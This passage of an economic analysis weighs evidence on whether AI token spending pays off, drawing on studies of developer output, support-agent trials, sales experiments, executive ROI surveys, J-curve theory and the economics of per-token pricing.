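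AI does not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

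The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit a target. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. As He and colleagues point out, though, these figures don't show what the extra code was worth.

The gain depended much more on the code than on the developer's seniority. In codebases created since 2022, developers submitted 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. The estimated increase in older codebases was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. METR's developers had also struggled with mature code. A bank with decades of old software shouldn't expect the same return as a start-up using the same model.

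The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. That is reassuring, but a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it, and people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the review work.

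Other data suggest that a flat reversal rate can hide problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites figures for 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. A company that counts only merged pull requests will therefore miss part of the cost. The figures don't show that the faults cost more than the extra code was worth, because incidents that grew quickly from a low base may still be few.

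### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request may never reach a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the merge, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable, because some apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

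The table shows how much each kind of output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of edits, and a release is a packaged version of the software. The supervised agents column combines several products that work alongside the developer, including Claude Code, which also has its own column.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 981% |
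| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 288% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 199% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 146% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 49% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 29% |

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the effect of agents that work without supervision. Adding the effects of the three generations of tools gives their headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

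Even the 30% is uncertain for a typical employer. The release figures cover only developers who had published releases before adopting AI, a minority of the sample. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but barely rose among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent. The averages also give a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time programmer. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like a company's engineers.

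Some of the measured increase may come from people adopting new tools just as they get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI features. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting gain, but developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits. That is well below the 109% increase for supervised agents, so busyness is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

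Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With their estimates, output Y at each stage depends on output X from the previous stage and human effort H as follows:

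Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

All three quantities equal 1 before AI. If a tool increased the amount of code without limit and human effort stayed the same, X⁻³ would approach zero and Y would approach 1.59, so the next stage could grow by at most 59%. After the remaining four stages, releases could grow by at most 9.5%.

This simple model has two parameters fitted to the autocomplete results, so it describes the pattern better than it proves the cause. But it helps explain why agents do better than autocomplete. Agents also help with later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests, and releases rose by 20% with agents, compared with 10% with autocomplete. The gap between code and finished software could narrow further if newer models need less human checking.

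Developers can release more software without people using more of it. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps didn't rise in Google's Android store or the Chrome extension store.

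The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and some apps may still gain users later. Their evidence also excludes software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. That is a serious gap for judging Karp's claim, because an insurer could save millions with a new claims system that never appears in an app store. The coding studies also end by spring 2026, before the current models were released.

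### Customer support

Support work is closer to a finished product, because each conversation ends with the customer's problem solved or unsolved. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 human support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

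The assistant in the study used GPT-3 and its rollout began in late 2020, as Sherwood News points out, yet the study is often cited as evidence about current AI. Some of the benefit seems to have come from agents learning. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before it was introduced, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

A larger randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a much smaller gain. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom received an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified the problem 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1%, or 5.7 seconds, shorter overall. Customer ratings rose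 by 0.042 points on a five-point scale.

With the assistant, customers had slightly better conversations, but no more of them had their problem solved. The share who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% on average, didn't fall. Weaker agents gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers returned, apparently because using the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which built the assistant, but they still reported that it made the company's best agents perform worse.

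Using the assistant probably had a larger effect than these averages, because agents with access to it followed its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Alibaba's agents also had a library of ready-made replies, so AI had less to improve than in the long technical conversations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

A 1.1% time saving can still cover the cost of the tokens. The agents in the trial averaged about 430 chats each over the four weeks. If each suggestion used 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, a month's suggestions would cost about $2 per agent at the current price of GPT-6.2 Sol, or 11 cents with GPT-6 Luna. In a 160-hour month, a 1.1% saving is almost two hours. The company would benefit if it had a use for those hours and the assistant did not cost much to build.

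### Writing, consulting and sales

Trials of office work have also found gains, though not on every task. *When the Scaffold Stays On* summarises an experiment in which ChatGPT made people more productive at professional writing and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers. In another experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer. Today's models can do much more, but a worker still has to recognise when a task is too hard for the model.

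People differ greatly in how well they can question a language model and check its answers. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised performance on average, but the size of the gain depended on this skill, and neither participants' grades nor their prior knowledge predicted it. Participants with poor skills gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

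What workers do with the time they save is less clear. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time but did not detectably change their mix of tasks. They may have done more of the same work, done it more carefully or finished earlier, and these outcomes differ greatly in value to an employer.

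The best evidence that AI can increase sales comes from seven randomised experiments at a large online retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared customers or products that received an AI feature with others that didn't. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. Better search and AI-written product descriptions typically added 2% to 3%, while the advertising uses had no detectable effect.

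The chatbot's effect was large partly because shoppers without it had no live help before buying. Most of the other experiments compared AI with human work. Fang and colleagues estimate a gain of about $5 per consumer a year across the four uses that raised sales. More visitors bought something, but the average basket didn't grow. Customers didn't return more goods or leave worse ratings.

These trials are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Karp's claim, because AI caused customers to spend more money. They don't show how much the platform earned, because the estimate measures sales rather than profit and doesn't subtract the cost of the AI. Managers had also picked the uses they thought most promising. One researcher worked for the platform and two consulted for it, though random assignment and the advertising results make it unlikely that their account is purely flattering.

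There is little comparable evidence on employees who sell to other businesses. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial at a large technology company, is measuring how often staff with an AI tool pitch to customers and how often those pitches succeed. It runs until the end of December 2026.

### When a token bill pays for itself

Suppose a developer costs a company $16,000 a month and, without AI, produces work worth exactly that. A monthly token bill pays for itself if AI raises the value of the work by at least the percentage that the bill adds to the developer's cost.

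| Monthly token bill | Rise needed in the value of output |
|---|---|
| $200 | 1.25% |
| $856 | 5.4% |
| $1,500 | 9.4% |
| $7,500 | 47% |

The percentages are lower if the developer's work is worth more than it costs, as an employer presumably hopes. If the work is worth $20,000 a month, a 7.5% rise in output would cover a $1,500 AI bill.

A $200 bill is easy to justify. Nearly every recent estimate of programmers' productivity gain is well above 1.25%, although METR's later results are too imprecise to exclude zero. At this price, a company would lose money only if it got almost nothing from the extra work.

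The company in He and colleagues' study spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. Their main estimate is that AI increased the number of pull requests by 46%, in which case the company would recover its spending if an extra pull request was worth 12% as much as an ordinary one. At their lowest estimate, a 14% increase, an extra pull request would have to be worth 38% as much.

Microsoft's 24% gain in pull requests would cover Uber's $1,500 cap for each coding tool if the extra ones were worth, on average, at least 39% as much as the rest. That seems achievable but isn't certain, because developers usually do the most valuable work first, and the extra pull requests may be jobs that nobody thought worth doing before.

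At $7,500, close to what the top 1% of firms on Ramp were spending per employee in the summer, the tokens need to add almost half of another developer's output to be worth the money. The 46% increase in pull requests that He and colleagues found would fall just short even if every extra pull request were as valuable as an ordinary one, and the 30% rise in releases falls well short. A firm may still have good reasons to spend this much, for instance if it resells the tokens inside its own product or has unusually capable users, but the average results don't support giving every developer this budget.

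The token bill is also only part of the cost. If colleagues spend $800 worth of time each month reviewing the extra code, the rise in output needed to break even on a $1,500 bill goes from 9.4% to 14.4%. Fixing faults and maintaining the extra code would increase that figure further.

A good average also doesn't justify the next increase in spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly Claude Code spending per developer at He and colleagues' company rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose only 1.7-fold, from about 26 to 44. Even if the tokens caused all of that growth, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens, compared with an average of $1.60 in July 2025. A developer who costs $16,000 a month and submits 26 pull requests costs about $615 per pull request, so $45 still looks cheap for another one of the same value, but it's expensive for one that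 nobody needed.

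## Do firms see a return?

Most trials on individual workers don't measure the effect on the employer's finances. Researchers usually assess whether a whole company gains by asking its executives, and the answers vary widely. In July 2025, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the share of organisations getting "zero return" from generative AI at 95%. In *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), a survey finished that same month, 74% of American business leaders reported a positive return. The first figure appears to support Karp's claim and the second to contradict it, so it matters what each study counted.

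### The 95% figure

The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report for MIT's Project NANDA, which develops technical standards for networks of AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

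| Share of organisations that had | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95% are all the organisations that had not successfully implemented a custom tool. Most of them had never piloted one, so they could not have earned a return on it. Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the headline to saying that 95% of a dating app's users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date. Among the organisations that had run a pilot, a quarter succeeded.

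The chatbot figures are even harder to reconcile with "zero return". Two in five organisations had successfully implemented a chatbot, and workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used their own AI tools. Challapally and colleagues set these benefits aside because chatbots mainly improve individual productivity rather than profit, even though a custom tool could count as a success for improving productivity alone.

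The report's definition of success also changes. Beside the chart, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, but the researchers never define "marked". In the appendix, the tool has to be in use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the researchers assessed its return six months after the pilot. A tool could fail because it paid back only slightly more than it cost, or because it needed more than six months after the pilot to show a return. Large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, according to the report.

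If the chart describes the 52 organisations interviewed, as Wiblin infers, then the 5% that succeeded were only two or three organisations. With three successes, sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and the organisations weren't a random sample.

Wiblin's preferred figure of 25% is even less reliable, because it would mean two or three successes among about ten organisations. That result is compatible with a true rate of 10% or 50%. Wiblin also says the successful projects quickly turned a profit, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because some may have raised productivity without affecting profit.

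Both sides have a stake in the argument. Challapally and colleagues conclude that AI tools fail because they don't learn from feedback or fit into workflows. They recommend agent systems that do both, and name NANDA's own technology as part of the foundation for them. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling such systems. 80,000 Hours has spent years warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful, and a finding that businesses get no use from it would be hard to reconcile with that warning.

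Few readers could check the figure when it spread. Wiblin found that the *Fortune* article that made it famous linked to a form for requesting the report and gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Investors took the figure as a judgment on AI in general and sold technology shares. Fortune (2025) soon published a second article explaining that this wasn't quite what the researchers had found.

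That leaves a modest finding about early custom tools, mostly running on 2024 models. Few companies had tried them, and most of those that had didn't see a clear benefit within months. This doesn't help Karp much, because a custom tool built on a model is closer to what Palantir sells than a chatbot subscription is, and the chatbots did better.

### What the larger surveys asked

Four larger surveys from the following year fall between the two extremes. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises technology buyers, surveyed IT managers. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) surveyed chief executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, reports a survey of executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey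 of employees at every level.

| Study | Who answered | When | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | People at 52 organisations | January to June 2025 | Success of custom AI tools | 5% of organisations succeeded |
| Korst and Puntoni | 801 senior decision-makers at large US companies | June and July 2025 | Return on generative AI to date | 74% positive |
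| Gartner | 782 IT infrastructure and operations leaders | November and December 2025 | AI uses within their own field | 28% fully succeeded and met ROI expectations, 20% failed |
| PwC | 4,454 chief executives | Published January 2026 | Revenue and costs over 12 months | 30% had more revenue, 26% lower costs, 56% neither |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | Productivity and jobs over three years | More than 80% saw no effect on either |
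| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | May and June 2026 | AI's contribution to operating profit | 37% saw some, about 6% saw a large one |

Korst and Puntoni asked the most generous question. Respondents judged the return on their organisation's generative AI projects "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", so they could rely on hearsay. The most favourable answer covered "clear financial returns or major operational improvements", so a quicker approvals process could count even if it did not affect profit. Of the respondents, 35% chose that answer, another 39% chose a milder positive one, and only 3% reported a negative return.

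Korst and Puntoni also found that 72% of respondents worked for organisations that formally measured their return on AI. The most common method, used by 47% of the organisations that measured it, was to assess employees' engagement or productivity, for example by clicks or hours of use. Slightly fewer tracked profits and losses. Counting clicks as a return is a mistake for the same reason as ranking engineers by tokens, because both measure how much people use AI rather than what the company gains from it.

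Gartner's 28% covers only AI that IT departments use to run their own systems, for instance to sort support tickets or repair faults automatically. Just over half of these projects neither fully succeeded nor failed outright. A project can also make money and still fall short of expectations. If managers expected a 300% return and got 100%, the project would miss its target but double the company's money. Many of the leaders who had seen a project fail told Gartner they had expected too much, too fast.

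In the PwC survey, 56% of chief executives said they had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs in the previous year. The other 44% reported at least one of the two, including 12% who reported both. A chief executive should know whether costs fell but may not know whether AI was the reason, and is unlikely to hear about small improvements, such as a claims team answering letters a day sooner.

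McKinsey's survey is the most recent of these, and its question on profit is the most demanding. The question concerns operating profit, or earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). The share who attributed any EBIT to AI was 37%, about the same as in 2025, even though the share of AI-using organisations that had begun using AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. The top 6% were respondents who attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also described AI's value as significant.

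Yet 80% of those who used AI at work told McKinsey that it had improved their productivity. Some of those gains may never have reached profit, and some people may have overestimated their own speed, as the developers in METR's study did.

Tinkoff and colleagues found more financial benefits when they asked about individual departments. Among respondents whose companies used AI in supply-chain management, about 41% said it had cut that department's costs, though usually by 10% or less. A saving of that size in one department can easily be too small to notice in the whole company's accounts. Many respondents may also have known little about those accounts, since fewer than half of those who answered the question on personal productivity were top executives.

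Yotzov and colleagues probably have the most representative sample, because they drew firms from defined groups instead of relying mainly on a consultancy's contacts. About 70% of the firms used AI. The typical executive expected much more from AI in the next three years than in the last three, and the average forecasts were a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs. However, businesses didn't have useful coding agents for most of the three years the executives looked back on, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

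### How one firm can produce opposite headlines

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on chatbots. The chatbots save its staff $1.4 million worth of time, which goes into clearing a backlog of internal paperwork, and allow the company to cancel a $900,000 outsourcing contract. The gross value is $2.3 million and the ROI is 130%, below the 300% that the managers who approved the project had hoped for.

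An executive at this company could truthfully tell Korst and Puntoni that the return was positive. But the company's costs have risen by $100,000 and its revenue hasn't changed. Its chief executive would therefore report neither lower costs nor higher revenue to PwC, and its finance director would tell McKinsey that AI had added nothing to profit. By Gartner's standard, the project fell short of expectations. Challapally and colleagues would have put the company in the 95% because it had no custom tool.

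Reported returns also vary with the respondent's seniority. In Korst and Puntoni's survey, 81% of vice-presidents and more senior executives reported a positive return, compared with 69% of managers and directors. The senior group may have better information, but they are also more likely to have approved the spending. Results also varied by industry, from 88% positive in technology and telecoms to 54% in retail. At companies with at least $2 billion in revenue, which are the most like Palantir's customers, 57% of respondents reported a positive return and a quarter said it was too early to tell.

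Most of the organisations running these surveys have something to sell. Google Cloud, which sells AI models, published a survey that also found that 74% of organisations were seeing a return. PwC and McKinsey, which advise companies on reorganising, both report that a minority of companies are doing well because they have prepared or reorganised properly. That finding could help them sell their advice. Korst is a partner at a consultancy and founded another that specialises in AI. These interests may not have distorted the answers, but they can influence which questions sponsors ask and which results they put in the headline. Yotzov and colleagues, who work mainly at universities and central banks, have less to gain.

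Surveys give conflicting answers even to simpler questions. As TechInformed points out, Gartner found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across the business and McKinsey found 44%, but the two surveyed different groups and defined scaling differently.

Some respondents couldn't have calculated a return, because not every company knows what it spends on AI. In a later survey of 1,303 people at companies with revenue of at least $50 million, Gartner (2026) found that about 11% of organisations didn't know what the respondent's department had spent on AI in 2025. TechInformed also cites a KPMG survey of 204 American business leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, in which only 26% of organisations had a full, real-time view of what their AI cost to run.

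This also makes it harder to learn from the companies that report large gains. McKinsey's top 6% were twice as likely as the rest to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact. Good measurement may have helped them choose better projects, or it may just have let them see gains that other companies were also making.

### What wage and payment records can establish

Studies based on records don't rely on executives' guesses, but most measure something other than the firm's return. In the best-known example, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots were likely to be useful, such as software development, accounting and customer support.

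Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed for workers who used chatbots and for those who didn't. An ambitious worker may both use AI and earn more for other reasons, so the researchers also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that left the choice to employees. By 2024, chatbots had not detectably changed earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations studied, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

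That is good causal evidence against large early effects on pay and hours, but it doesn't show that employers gained nothing. The workers reported saving about 3% of their time. If a worker costs $80,000 a year, 3% is worth $2,400, about ten times the annual price of a $20-a-month subscription. The employer's share of that depends on what the worker does with the saved time, but pay and hours would look the same either way. The study also ends before agents became common.

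Ramp and Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data, have studied 21,000 American firms, using records of what each firm spent and whether its workforce grew or shrank. The main difficulty with such data is telling whether AI caused the change. A start-up that has just raised $50 million may hire 40 people and buy AI tools in the same month, but it would have grown without the tools. Comparing each firm with its own past accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for a change, such as new funding, that happens when the firm starts using AI. A larger workforce doesn't prove a return either, since a firm may hire because AI has made its employees more valuable or because it has money to waste.

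A convincing study of returns would give AI to some firms and not others at random, then follow their profits for several years. The next best would compare firms that got access at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as happened with the support agents whose employer introduced an assistant gradually. Until someone runs either kind of study on whole companies, records can rule out some large effects but not show what the average firm earns on its tokens.

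### Why a large return can be invisible

Even perfect accounts might not reveal a good return at a typical firm, because the typical firm spends so little. In July the median firm on Ramp was spending about $12 per employee a month on AI, or $144 a year. Suppose every dollar produced five dollars of value, an ROI of 400%. At a firm with revenue of $200,000 per employee, the gain would be:

5 × $144 = $720, and $720 / $200,000 = 0.36% of revenue

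A firm's revenue per employee can easily change by 5% in a year because it raised its prices, lost a customer or left some jobs unfilled. The gain from AI would be about a fourteenth as large, so a finance director could not distinguish it from these other changes.

Researchers can average over many firms, but they would need a lot of them. Suppose revenue per employee varies between otherwise similar firms with a standard deviation of 5%, and that a researcher assigns AI at random to half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.36% gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of firms needed in each group is:

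n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 0.36² ≈ 3,000

Without random assignment, even 6,000 firms might not be enough to measure AI's effect, because a small pre-existing difference between firms that buy AI and firms that don't could be larger than the effect.

By the same arithmetic, most firms can't reach McKinsey's top group. If profit is 10% of revenue, the firm in the example makes $20,000 per employee, and 5% of that is $1,000. To add $1,000 of profit after paying $144 for AI, it would need nearly eight dollars of value for every dollar spent, all of it reaching profit. A firm could use AI extremely well and still not qualify because it had bought so little.

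Waste would be just as hard to spot, because if the firm got nothing for its $144, it would lose only 0.07% of its revenue.

Heavy spenders don't have this excuse. In October, the top 1% of firms on Ramp were spending $10,200 a month per employee, which comes to $122,400 a year. If such a firm had revenue of $200,000 per employee, its tokens would have to produce value equal to 61% of revenue to cover their cost, and a fivefold gain would be three times its revenue. A start-up may be spending ahead of sales it hopes to make, but an established company with that bill and no visible improvement should probably conclude that it isn't getting its money's worth.

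National productivity statistics have the same problem on a larger scale, because AI can cut the cost of the tasks it takes over by a seventh and barely affect the national figures. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

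Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of tools that are now several generations old, and today's agents can do many more tasks. Doubling both inputs would quadruple the gain to about 2.7%. That would still be less than 0.3% a year, small enough that a shift in the industry mix or a data revision could hide it.

### Gains that arrive late

Some economists expect firms to do worse before they do better. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a new general-purpose technology benefits firms only after they have invested in things that accountants mostly don't record as assets, such as new procedures, training and well-organised data. While employees do this work, the firm pays their wages but has less to sell. Later it benefits from the improvements without any matching expense. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly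 in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm normally produces 100 units of output a year. While it redesigns its work around AI, it produces 96 in the first year and 98 in the second. From the third year it produces 103 with the same staff, so it has made up the 6 lost units by the end of the fourth year and is ahead from then on. Anyone who surveyed the firm in the first two years would record a failure. A researcher who allowed six months after a pilot, as Challapally and colleagues did, would be measuring output when it was at its lowest.

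The usual precedent is electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

A more recent study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers. It found that firms adopting AI for production had lower productivity and profitability at first, especially older firms. Among firms that survived, earlier adopters grew faster over time, but leaving out the firms that failed makes any risky investment look better. The firms studied were using AI in factories before ChatGPT existed, and they weren't buying tokens.

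McKinsey's survey also fits the theory. Nearly three-quarters of the top group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the top group is only 92 people describing their own organisations, and a company that is already doing well can more easily afford to redesign its work.

Sceptics object that the J-curve can excuse any failure, because its proponents can always say that a firm whose profits haven't risen is still in the dip. The comparison with electricity is also selective, because historians know that electricity eventually paid off. Firms that reorganised around a technology that never paid off would have looked the same in the first few years.

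The theory is testable if its supporters say in advance which firms should gain and when. Firms that began reorganising in 2023 or 2024 should by now be outperforming similar firms that bought the same tools without reorganising. If they aren't, the theory is doubtful. McKinsey's figure has stayed at 37%, which is weak evidence against the theory because more companies have now had time to get through the dip. However, new adopters each year could be holding the average down.

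There should also be signs of the investment itself, such as companies retraining people or redesigning jobs. Without either, they have no reason to expect returns to rise later. Korst and Puntoni found that investment in training had fallen by eight percentage points in a year, while 88% of leaders expected AI budgets to grow. Such companies may be buying tokens without making the changes needed to benefit from them.

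Four in five of the executives Korst and Puntoni surveyed expected a positive return within two to three years, or by mid-2028 at the latest. Those in the NBER survey expected their 1.4% productivity gain by about early 2029. These forecasts deserve some scepticism. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

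In a survey involving the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, finance chiefs put AI's effect on productivity at 1.8%, but the gain measured through revenue was only 0.6%. Supporters of the J-curve would expect the revenue to come later, while sceptics would say the finance chiefs are overestimating the effect. Another two or three years of revenue data from the same firms should show who is right.

Even if the J-curve is real, it justifies spending on reorganisation more than spending on tokens, because a new claims process or a trained workforce lasts for years, while tokens are used once. A company whose productivity has dipped could test its new process with a small token budget and buy more once the process worked, probably at a lower price. Waiting is a disadvantage if competitors learn faster or if employees need heavy use to find out what the models can do. But a large token bill isn't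 an investment if the company hasn't changed how it works.

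## Does charging by the token show that tokens are worth little?

Surveys and accounts leave it unclear what most firms get for their money, but Karp thought that the labs' charging by the token showed that tokens are worth little. He told CNBC that if he could make a customer $1 billion, he would ask for 30% of it. "Why are they charging for tokens if it's so valuable?" he asked, according to both PC Gamer and the interview transcript.

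Karp argues that a seller who could make a customer $1 billion would want a share of the gain. Because OpenAI and Anthropic charge per token instead, he concludes that they must doubt their tokens produce gains on that scale. His argument depends on an unstated premise, that sellers price by value whenever they have real value to sell. If sellers of very useful products also charge by the unit, we can't infer what the labs believe from the fact that they charge per token.

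### Why useful things can be cheap

Kahn answers Karp with the example of electricity. The power company charges for each unit used, whatever the customer does with it, and that doesn't show that electricity is useless to a hospital. Similarly, Microsoft charges a set amount for its office software and doesn't ask for a percentage when a PowerPoint deck wins a contract.

Competition explains much of this. The agent described earlier uses $1.34 of tokens per finished software fix, and each fix is worth $60 to the company. A lab that wanted 30% of that value would charge $18. If a second lab could do the same job, it could win the customer by charging $10, and the first could respond by charging $5. The labs would stop cutting prices only when a further cut meant losing money. The fix would still be worth $60, and the customer would keep nearly all of that value.

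Competition hasn't pushed the labs' prices down to cost, at least for their best models. Rolfes estimated in July that a frontier model cost $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, while Claude Opus 4.8 sold for $25, a gross margin of about 70%. Anthropic's customers also pay several times the cost of serving them, according to its accounts. Karp treats charging by the token as if it determined how much a lab can charge, but a lab with a valuable product can take some of that value by raising its price per token.

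Rolfes estimated that Meta, at the cheap end of the market, was charging $4.25 for output that cost about $7 to serve. Meta can afford this because it earns its money from advertising. If Muse Spark and Opus both write a usable letter, the letter is worth the same to the insurer that sends it, even though Opus cost almost six times as much per token. The price difference reflects the sellers' costs, rivals and strategies, as well as how reliable buyers think each model is.

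### How to charge for value without seeing it

A seller with no competitors would still have trouble charging 30% of the gain, because it doesn't know how much each customer gains. If it asked, customers would have a reason to understate their gain. Selling different quantities partly solves this problem.

Suppose a lab has two customers. The first would gain $200 from a small budget of tokens and $220 from a large one, because it has little work for the model. The second would gain $300 from the small budget and $1,000 from the large one. The lab can't tell them apart, so it offers both the small budget for $190 and the large one for $880. The first customer buys the small budget and comes out $10 ahead. The second would come out $110 ahead with the small budget and $120 ahead with the large one, so it buys the large one. Leaving serving costs aside, the lab collects $1,070 of a possible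 $1,220 without asking either customer about its profits.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the general version. In their model, a customer has many tasks and knows how much accuracy is worth on each. More tokens improve accuracy, but each extra token helps less than the one before. The seller is a monopolist that knows only how these values are distributed across customers. Under one common assumption about how tokens improve accuracy, a single number summarises everything the seller needs to know about a customer:

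θ = (average of wᵏ over all tasks)^(1/k), with k = 1 / (1 − α − β)

Here w is the value of accuracy on a task, and α and β measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. Because k is greater than 1, the most valuable tasks count for more than in an ordinary average. Two customers with the same θ choose the same contract, even if one is a law firm and the other is a games studio.

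The seller doesn't need to know what customers use the tokens for, either. In one worked example, a seller that controls only the total number of tokens makes about 10% less profit than one that can also dictate how customers divide them between tasks.

In a later version of the paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), the most profitable contract is a committed budget. The customer pays for the budget and then spends it on any mix of tokens, each priced at what it costs the seller to supply. Bergemann and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all use elements of this pricing.

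So a seller can charge for tokens because it knows they are valuable but can't tell how valuable they are to each buyer. The model assumes that tokens are valuable, so it isn't evidence that real ones are. It also assumes that customers know what their tasks are worth, which many of the executives Karp described apparently don't. It leaves out contracts based on the customer's actual gains, so it doesn't show whether a seller would prefer one.

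### Why a share of the gain is hard to agree on

A contract for 30% of the gain requires an estimate of the gain, which can depend heavily on the method. Pull requests more than doubled at the company studied by He and colleagues, but their estimates of AI's effect ranged from 14% to 46%. If the company's programming had been worth $100 million a year and every extra pull request was as valuable as an ordinary one, a lab with a 30% share would be owed $4.2 million by the lowest estimate and $13.8 million by the highest. The lab would bill about $33 million if it took credit for the whole increase.

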